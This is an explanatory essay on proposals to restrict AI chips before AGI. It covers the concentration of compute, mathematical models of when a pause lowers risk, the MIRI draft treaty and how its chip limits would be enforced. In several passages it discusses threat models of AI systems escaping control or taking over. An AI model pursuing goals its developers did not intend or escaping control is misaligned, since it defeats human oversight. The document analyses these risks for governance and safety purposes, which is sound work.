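# Should advanced computing be locked down before AGI arrives?

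## What would locking down advanced computing mean?

A lockdown of advanced computing is a temporary legal restriction on making, owning or using the specialised chips that power artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters want governments to hold back the most capable AI systems until developers know how to build them safely, and they target chips because developers cannot build such systems without them. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds people at all of it.

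Definitions of AGI vary. The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He objects that the common phrase "human-level AI" does not specify which humans or which abilities. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) instead defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks), each at or above the level of the most capable people.

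### Compute, and why chips are the target

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. In training, computers repeatedly adjust these weights until the network scores well on its tasks. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both training and inference need compute, meaning computing power and the chips that supply it.

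Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, called FLOP. One H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs up to 1,979 trillion FLOP per second at low precision, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A run of that size would take one H100 about 160 years at full speed, or 10,000 H100s about six days. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at their peak rate.

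Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak rate by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. In an example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Compute is one of three main inputs to AI, alongside algorithms and data. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained in the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that compute is the easiest of the three to control. Chips come from a small number of sources, and each is a physical object that only one party can use at a time, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset.

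Chips are also expensive and hard to hide in quantity. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). One such chip uses about as much power as an average American home, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them therefore needs as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can spot its transmission lines and cooling equipment. The supplement also notes that the approach is limited because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A government that stopped all large training runs would leave existing models in service.

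### Who makes the chips and who owns them

Most companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia and Google, do not manufacture them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses them to make almost all of the world's advanced processors. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single unit, a step called advanced packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield, and concludes that governments could halt the production of new AI chips today if they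 had to.

China is building its own supply chain, with uneven results. The market commentator Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that ASML ships no extreme ultraviolet machines to China. He cites an estimate that 26% of the chips from the 7-nanometre production line at SMIC, China's main foundry, work, compared with 90% at TSMC. But the Chinese company CXMT has begun making small quantities of a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, so there may soon be more than three makers of such memory.

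Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of them were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total.

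OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known developers of AI models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 |
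| SpaceXAI | 0.6 |

The margins of error are wide, but the total of about 6 million is well under half of the chips then running. The rest served smaller developers and cloud customers, or did work such as choosing advertisements and posts on social media. Restricting all AI chips would therefore affect many businesses that have no part in trying to build AGI.

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share by number of chips is larger, about 18%, because many of its chips are weak.

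All of these totals are growing fast. The world's AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). By July 2026 the 60 or so largest AI data centres, some of them still under construction, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) equates this with roughly 27% of deployed AI compute, which would put the world total near 44 million, more than twice the amount sold by the end of 2025.

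### Degrees of restriction

Governments could restrict compute in at least six ways, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

1. Reporting duties. Developers or data-centre owners tell a government how much compute they use. Nobody has to stop anything.
2. Registration of chips. Every owner declares what it has and where. Heim suggested a register of everybody with more than 5,000 chips. Such a register would fill a real gap, since Koopmanschap and Barten infer from Epoch AI's data that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no publicly known owner.
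3. A cap on training runs. The law sets a number of FLOP, and developers may not exceed it, or need permission to do so. Aguirre wants hard caps on the operation of models as well as on training, so that AI neither becomes too powerful nor runs too fast.
4. A halt to new data centres. Existing sites keep running, but companies may not build more. Without further rules they could still put newer chips into old buildings.
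5. A halt to chip production. The total stops growing. At the recent pace of growth, about 70% of all AI compute is less than a year old, so a halt would soon leave the world with far less than it would otherwise have had.
6. Removal of existing chips. Owners hand their chips over to monitored facilities, where inspectors watch how they are used or keep them switched off.

The two halts, the removal of chips and a binding cap on training all count as a lockdown, because they restrict what people may make, own or do. Reporting and registration requirements do not, although a government would need both before it could enforce anything stronger. A cap set above any training run that developers plan would change nothing, while a very low one would stop most AI research. American export controls are meant to restrict which foreign buyers, above all those in China, may have the strongest chips,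 and they do not limit the total number of chips in the world.

Few authors who have worked out enforcement in detail advocate the severe measures. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, four require official approval before training, and two would cap chip production. Only one, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would gather existing chips into monitored facilities.

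A lockdown differs from a permanent ban in that its supporters expect it to end. Aguirre would allow more powerful systems once people have the scientific understanding and the institutions to build them safely. Nobody can say in advance when developers will meet that condition. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares speak of preventing superintelligence for decades. If developers never met Aguirre's condition, the lockdown would become a permanent ban in practice, so it matters who judges whether they have met it.

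### Where the idea comes from

The idea dates back to at least 2012, when the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that global regulation of chip factories could delay brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. The first call for a halt to reach a wide public came in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. The proposals of 2025 focused on hardware. Aguirre asked for limits built into chips, and Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement described how governments could end the production of AI chips.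 *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposed limiting chip progress to reduce energy use and increase competition. By 2026 calls for slower development had multiplied, and there were enough detailed schemes for Koopmanschap and Barten to compare eight.

### What "before AGI arrives" means in December 2026

AI has advanced since most of these proposals appeared. In March 2025 Aguirre judged that general-purpose systems matched typical people on a wide variety of tasks, and experts in some fields, but lagged in autonomy, including long-range planning. He cited forecasts of a 25% chance that AGI, by some definition, would arrive within one to two years (March 2027 at the latest) and a 50% chance that it would arrive within two to five.

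Commercial demand for autonomy has since grown. Businesses now pay for AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI notes that demand was growing explosively at the time, particularly for coding and agentic work. These sales suggest that agents do work worth paying for, but they are only indirect evidence of ability and fall far short of showing that an agent could take over any professional's job.

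Anthropic built a model called Claude Mythos in 2026. It was the first model to raise serious national security concerns, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research and interviews on global problems. The article predicts that Chinese developers will have an equally capable model within months.

Some people say AGI is already here, and much of the disagreement is about how to define it. They have a good case if AGI means typical human performance on a broad range of tests. Their case is much weaker if AGI has to match people across nearly all intellectual work, and weaker still under Aguirre's standard, which also requires the system to act independently at the level of the most capable people. No developer has publicly demonstrated a system that does this.

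A lockdown that began in December 2026 would come too late to prevent capable general-purpose AI. Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, and no government can recall the copies. Computing power equivalent to tens of millions of H100 chips is already in place. A lockdown could still delay systems that do nearly all intellectual work unsupervised, and superintelligence after them. Someone who believes that AGI has already arrived could support a lockdown just to delay superintelligence.

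The argument for a lockdown depends on the claim that AGI would be less dangerous if it came later, because people would have used the time to prepare. Many opponents reply that no government, company or international body should be trusted with such controls for as long as they would have to last. Others object that rivals would get ahead of any country that restricted itself. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, estimates that the United States leads China by six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts".

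## Would a delay make the arrival of AGI safer?

The case for delay rests on three premises. AGI becomes less dangerous as researchers learn how to make it safe. That learning takes time, which money and talent can only partly replace. If a lockdown gave researchers more time, someone would use it for this work. If all three are true, AGI will be safer the later it comes, at least up to a point. But during the wait, other dangers continue and people die of diseases that AGI might have cured.

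Supporters of a lockdown mainly fear loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and becomes too capable for anyone to stop. Alignment researchers try to find ways to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Safety research is broader and also covers methods for testing models and understanding what happens inside them.

### Carlsmith's argument for restraint

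The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe development depends on three abilities. They are safety progress (developing new levels of AI safely), risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting how dangerous a given step would be), and capability restraint (steering or holding back development when safety requires it). Restraint achieves little without the other two. A society that stops development without learning how to make AI safer only postpones the danger, and it won't know when to stop or restart if it can't measure the danger.

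Developers build AI in stages, and at each stage they must learn enough to make the next one safe. If the next stage arrives before they have learned enough, the failure could kill or disempower everyone. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the safety research, because human researchers are too few and too slow, but those systems will need time too. Opponents of restraint can deny that such a failure is realistic, but Carlsmith says they have settled for "our plan is to die" if they accept that it is realistic and still reject restraint.

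He asks for less than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Above all, he wants governments to have the option of stopping, which he calls "building the brakes". He believes a wise and well-coordinated world would hold superintelligence back for several years. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, rather than wait for one long pause to solve the problem for good. Regulators could adjust the standard if unapproved projects were catching up.

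Carlsmith also concedes that a restriction on chips probably couldn't last for decades, because AI methods would keep improving and inspectors can hardly monitor research. He grants that international controls might concentrate power dangerously, or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. He accepts that these drawbacks could make every available scheme not worth adopting, even if AI still poses a serious risk.

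### When a pause lowers the risk

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, states the argument mathematically. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%.

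The hazard has two sources. Operating a powerful model is dangerous for as long as it runs, and building a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts but leaves the first. Meanwhile safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which reduces every later hazard by the same proportion. Three quantities then decide whether a pause helps:

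- A is the hazard still ahead if development continues.
- w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current models.
- m is the monthly growth of safety knowledge. For small values it is roughly the share of all later hazard that a month of research removes, so m = 0.05 means about 5%.

A one-month pause removes about m × A of hazard and adds about w. Gan proves that a pause of any length lowers the total risk if and only if m × A is greater than w, provided development then follows the same path at the same pace. A pause of n months changes the total hazard by −[(1 − e^(−mn))/m] × (mA − w).

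To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a pause lasts 12 months, A is 0.69 (a 50% chance of catastrophe without a pause), and w is 0.005.

| | Productive research (m = 0.05) | Weak research (m = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard during the pause | 0.045 | 0.058 |
| Hazard after the pause | 0.379 | 0.650 |
| Total hazard | 0.424 | 0.708 |
| Chance of catastrophe | about 35% | about 51% |

The pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points if research is productive, but raises it slightly if research is weak, because a year of exposure to existing models adds more risk than the new knowledge removes. To break even, research has to remove about 0.7% of the later hazard each month (w divided by A).

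The direction of the effect depends only on the ratio of w to A. So someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can still conclude that a pause would lower it, as long as today's models are much safer than future ones. The reduction in percentage points would be smaller than for someone with a higher estimate, and other drawbacks could more easily outweigh it.

Gan takes the numbers for his own scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario covers the 18 months between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe in that period is 75%, and a 12-month pause at the start reduces it to 40%. These figures are not evidence that a pause would work, because Gan chose the value of m, about 0.086, to reproduce the 40%, which is the forecasters' own estimate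 for a regime in which outside assessors cap each company's risk. The 75% is also high. For comparison, Gan cites a forecast of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%.

Nobody has measured m, which is the greatest weakness in the case for delay and limits what a government can promise. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the hazard from each of three leading companies below about 1.6% a month and delay development by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, without safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that limit. Researchers would need at least 17 months to close the gap, even with all the companies' compute. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both limits. If it were at least 0.69 times as productive, the companies could meet both by spending the first year only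 on safety research and then repeating the original development path, which would use a smaller share of their compute because the supply would have grown. Halting chip production would remove that growth and make both limits harder to meet.

The formula also counts only the danger from AI. Under it, if a pause helps at all, a longer one always helps more. In the illustration with productive research, the chance of catastrophe keeps falling towards 10% as the pause goes on, so there is never a right date to end it. Real pauses have a best length only because waiting has other downsides and easy discoveries run out.

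### Can safety research advance without stronger models?

Some researchers doubt that they would learn much from an early pause, since the systems they worry about do not exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that before AGI exists, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they do not know which design will matter. Once they have the actual system, they can run it under controlled conditions, probe its failures and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by slower progress as the easy problems run out.

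In one scenario in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI is available, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% a year again. In this scenario, the best pause between AGI becoming available and its release is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to move quickly towards AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it. A lockdown that begins before AGI would instead slow progress towards it.

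Gan reaches nearly the opposite result in his main scenario, where earlier months of pause reduce risk more than later ones. A month gained at the start makes all the development that follows safer. By month 16 of 18, pausing on the usual research budget increases the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains. Gan then changes two assumptions in favour of waiting, so that research productivity triples as models improve and half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later models. The best time to start a pause moves to about month nine, but the chance of catastrophe is then 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% for a pause at the outset.

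Bostrom and Gan disagree mostly because they think the danger begins at different stages. In Bostrom's model, catastrophe can happen only when someone launches the system, so researchers can safely study a finished AGI in the laboratory. In Gan's model, the system can escape control while they study it. If the hazard stayed for a month at the level reached near the end of his full-speed scenario, operating and improving the newest models would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe. A late pause therefore makes more sense if developers can be trusted to contain an AGI, and an early one if they can't.

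A late pause also requires good timing. In Gan's scenario, AI covers the upper half of its capability range in the last three months. A government that waited for a clear signal might have only weeks to act.

An early lockdown would still leave researchers with today's models, which can write programs and help with research. Carlsmith regards safety research by AI systems as the main purpose of restraint, though some supporters disagree. He notes that if alignment is hopeless with anything like current methods, the time might be better spent on technologies that enhance human abilities. Developing these would probably take far longer than a few years, and enhanced researchers would eventually have to work on real AI systems too.

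So the objection weakens the case for an early lockdown but does not defeat it. In the model, even knowledge that loses half its value is worth having if there is enough of it. The objection would defeat the case if almost nothing learned from current AI systems applied to AGI, and nobody can rule that out before AGI exists.

### What other dangers continue during a delay?

A safe superintelligence might help to remove existing threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so every year of delay prolongs humanity's exposure to them. Carlsmith puts the chance that something other than AI kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if superintelligence would remove this risk, a year of delay would reduce the total risk if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. He thinks safety research could easily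 achieve that yearly reduction for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

The 0.1% is a rough guess, and it might rise during the delay. Existing AI models could help more people make biological weapons, and defences may not keep up. Carlsmith counts this as a reason to pause earlier, before such models spread. Bostrom adds swarms of autonomous drones, damage to political life and a higher risk of major war to the dangers. He expects any sudden change in death rates around the arrival of AGI to be for the worse, since new medicines need years of trials before they save many lives. In the scenario with AGI five years away, doubling the death rate cuts the best pause from about nine months to four months if the initial risk is 20%, and from five years to 1.3 years if it is 95%.

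Slowing development can be worse than stopping it. A slower company spends longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones, and still has to take every risky step. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that stretched Gan's 18 months to 30 by limiting research compute would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points. Limits on the growth of compute might have a similar effect if they slowed AI without halting it.

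A short delay is still better on balance as long as existing AI is much less dangerous than AGI would be. The case for delay is weaker if models that anyone can download become capable of causing mass deaths, because a lockdown would leave those models in circulation while postponing AI that might help defend against them.

### Would anyone use the time?

How much a lockdown improves safety depends on how governments and companies use the extra months. In Gan's scenario, companies initially devote 50% of their compute to making AI more capable, 5% to safety and the rest to customers. If they keep safety research at its usual level during a one-year pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. If they also give safety research the compute freed from capability research, the chance falls to 15%. If they use all their compute to serve customers, his formula gives about 57%.

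A law that only banned large training runs would make that last outcome likely, because a company with idle chips would want to sell more services. A lockdown that switched the chips off could be worse still, since much safety research requires running experiments on models. Supporters therefore need a scheme that reserves compute for safety research. Inspectors would struggle to police it, because a company can learn from the same experiment how to make a model safer and how to make it more capable.

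Someone must also decide when development is safe enough to resume. Carlsmith thinks a single country could follow the way aircraft and medicines are regulated. A company would submit its safety case to a neutral agency that keeps the company's secrets and builds no AI itself. He sees no such neutral party between rival countries. American officials would assume that anything they showed an international body would leak to China, where a hidden project could use it. A treaty might have to stop all development and leave the question of restarting for later, which he considers a serious flaw.

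Officials might never feel ready to end a delay. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the officials who decide are never very old or very ill, each generation of them may prefer to wait a little longer. Some campaigners want formal proof or near-universal agreement that AI is safe before a restriction ends. Carlsmith thinks such absolute standards are a mistake even in an ideal world, because they ignore the risks that build up in the meantime.

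A badly timed pause could do harm beyond the time lost. Bostrom warns that if a pause came so early that it seemed pointless, people would be less willing to pause again when it mattered. He also fears that the rules could produce paperwork without reducing risk, and that unused chips and methods could build up and make progress explosive once the restriction ends.

This premise depends more on political choices than the other two do. A legislature can decide who receives compute and money during a lockdown, though nobody can determine in advance how productive safety research will be. A proposal that doesn't specify who would receive these resources has not shown that a delay would make AGI safer.

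### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

In his paper, he counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a superintelligence that goes well would reduce everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, a launch would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. The threshold is this high almost entirely because of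 the 1,400-year life expectancy. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

The more useful question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times, on the assumption that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
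|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting gains little. A long wait makes sense when the initial risk is high and research makes steady but gradual progress. The best wait is also longer if people care less about the distant future, because the prospect of living for centuries then matters less to them. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to zero.

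Some of these answers depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the world's population. The true rate starts lower and rises as people age, so his formula overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three.

In his model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk exceeds (d₀ − d₁)/(d₀ + r), where d₀ and d₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AGI and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. With his death rates and a 10% yearly fall in risk, the threshold is about 19%, so a society that starts at 20% would wait only eight months. If d₀ is 0.8% instead, the threshold drops to about 6% and the wait grows to about 11 years. The right figure is somewhat lower than 11 years, because today's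 population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but it is still far more than eight months. If the initial risk is 5%, immediate launch is best under either death rate.

Besides causing deaths, a delay would make poor people wait longer for cheap goods and services, and Bostrom warns that a pause might cause a recession. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want AGI sooner than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore accept a shorter delay. Gan measures only the loss in the value of AI services to customers. Under his policy of a year's safety research followed by normal development, customers lose 13% of that value over five years if companies give safety all the compute they can spare. They would get no services at all for the first two and a half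 years.

The size of these losses depends on what people can do without AGI. Aguirre's proposal calls for developers to build powerful but limited tools, which he hopes could deliver much of the benefit. Carlsmith agrees that such tools could do a great deal but expects them to deliver less than Aguirre hopes. If limited AI speeds up medical research, a delay does less harm in two ways, since fewer people die while they wait and more live to see AGI.

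The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper partly supports that reading, because when Bostrom lets society choose the date of AGI as well as the length of the pause, the best plan is often to reach AGI sooner than expected. But he also recommends a pause at the end, states that his models do not by themselves support any policy, and warns that he has left out important considerations. The largest of these is future people. Ignoring them when the whole future of humanity is at risk seems to Carlsmith "a morally glaring omission".

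### Present lives and future lives

Two people who agree on every fact can disagree about a delay because one counts only people alive now and the other counts everyone who might ever live. If one more year of safety research lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.4 percentage points, that would be equivalent to saving 32 million of the world's eight billion people. About 60 million people would die during that year, and a superintelligence that went well might have saved most of them, so someone who counts only people alive now should prefer to launch.

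For someone who counts future lives, the 60 million deaths are still a terrible loss, but humanity survives them, and its future could contain vastly more people than are alive today. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so the main harm of waiting a year is the 0.1% chance that some other catastrophe ends humanity first. A 0.4-point reduction in risk is four times as large, so this person should wait. Carlsmith uses the same two rates to conclude that a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whose interests count.

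The different starting points also affect how much risk people should accept at launch. Damon Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found to his surprise that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, because they will die anyway if they wait too long. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for humanity if they reduce existential risk, so his two papers differ more in whose lives they count than in their logic.

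Governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so the present-lives view is closer to how they normally decide. It also allows a delay of several years if the risk is high and safety research makes good progress. Concern for future people does not justify every lockdown, because one that led to permanent authoritarian rule, or kept humanity from ever building safe superintelligence, could harm future generations more than any other group.

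## How would a lockdown work?

A delay helps only if governments can stop the training runs they want to postpone. Under MIRI's draft treaty, existing chips would stay in service and inspectors would monitor their use. A newer plan, the "hardwired pause" of October 2026, would replace today's chips with ones that run AI models but are of no practical use for training them.

### The MIRI draft agreement

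Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Its members would sort training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

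To make these limits enforceable, members would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare hobbyists and many small laboratories. Companies could still run existing models at the monitored sites. Members would also ban some research into AI methods and stop exporting AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-member countries. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the forbidden project by other means.

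Scher and colleagues expect the treaty might have to last for decades. They would introduce it in stages, beginning with measures that build trust and openness between governments. They accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI, and that neither government is willing to sign such a treaty today.

Both thresholds are low by the standards of models people already use. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. Those runs were about four and five times the treaty's limit. The largest runs exceed it by far more. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the hardwired pause, told the magazine Nautilus that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. If each chip was only as fast as an H100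 and ran at 40% of its peak rate, the training run used at least 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 400 times the limit.

Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs much smaller than those behind models of that size, even though such models are in daily use and have not caused a catastrophe. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. They also cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of today's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP runs in about five and a half years. They leave the exact numbers to negotiators.

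### How much could 16 chips do?

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A run of 10²² FLOP would therefore take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. The same calculation for other group sizes gives:

| Number of H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
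| 8 | 36 days | 10 years | 4,000 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 4 months |

Someone with 16 chips would thus need less than three weeks to finish a run that requires approval, with no inspector in the building. A forbidden run would take about five years, by which time the chips would be old and the model probably out of date. The limit on chips is therefore a strong barrier to runs of 10²⁴ FLOP but a weak one to runs of 10²² FLOP. Training at 8-bit precision lowers the barrier because it roughly doubles a chip's speed. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would then need about a week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴ FLOP.

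In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of eight H100s, which would double all these times. Someone with eight H100s could still reach 10²² FLOP in five weeks.

The limit also works only if people cannot combine many small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they worked together perfectly, but in practice they would lose much of their speed. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip in a training run has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so developers link tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections inside one system. If researchers found good ways to train over slower connections, governments would have to lower the limit or watch the traffic between sites.

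### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Governments must track new chips from the factory to a monitored site, find the chips that already exist, and make sure that no one uses monitored chips to break the rules. They think today's methods could handle new and monitored chips, because in the worst case governments could halt production or cut the power. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because as a violation takes fewer chips, inspectors have to search more and smaller places. The eight proposals they compared focus more on watching known chips than on finding hidden ones.

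Most owners would declare their chips when their country joined. To find the rest, Scher and colleagues would have police and intelligence agencies combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on power use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. They reject a purely voluntary register because each of the two leading powers would assume the other was hiding chips. They also argue that old chips will matter even if new ones soon outnumber them, because a hidden cluster is just as dangerous when the rest of the world has more chips.

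Public information already identifies the owners of many AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Less is known about where the chips are. In a separate project on large data centres, Epoch AI identified sites that held only 15% of the chips.

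Governments have better sources than a research institute. Fithian points out that a business spending $10 million on computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who also worked on the hardwired pause, is more confident. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he reports that he and his co-authors think governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. No government has attempted such a census, so the figure is a forecast.

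Even that rate of success might not be enough for the MIRI treaty. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so missing 0.1% of them would leave 20,000 unaccounted for. If a single owner held them all, it could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty forbids, in about a day and a half. A run the size of Astra's would take more than a year and a half. The census could therefore be thorough enough to prevent a new frontier model but far from thorough enough to enforce a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

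Satellites have a similar limitation. They reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. As the table shows, 10,000 H100s can exceed the treaty's limit in three days. Satellites would be much more useful against the kind of violation Fithian has in mind, in which a country diverts more than 100,000 chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. To enforce a low threshold, governments would have to rely on records and informers.

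### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the owners use them for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that one country might want to check about another, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, the uses of a finished model and the amount of compute. Some claims are much harder to check than others. An inspector who can enter the building can count chips fairly easily, but deciding whether a program is harmless may be close to impossible.

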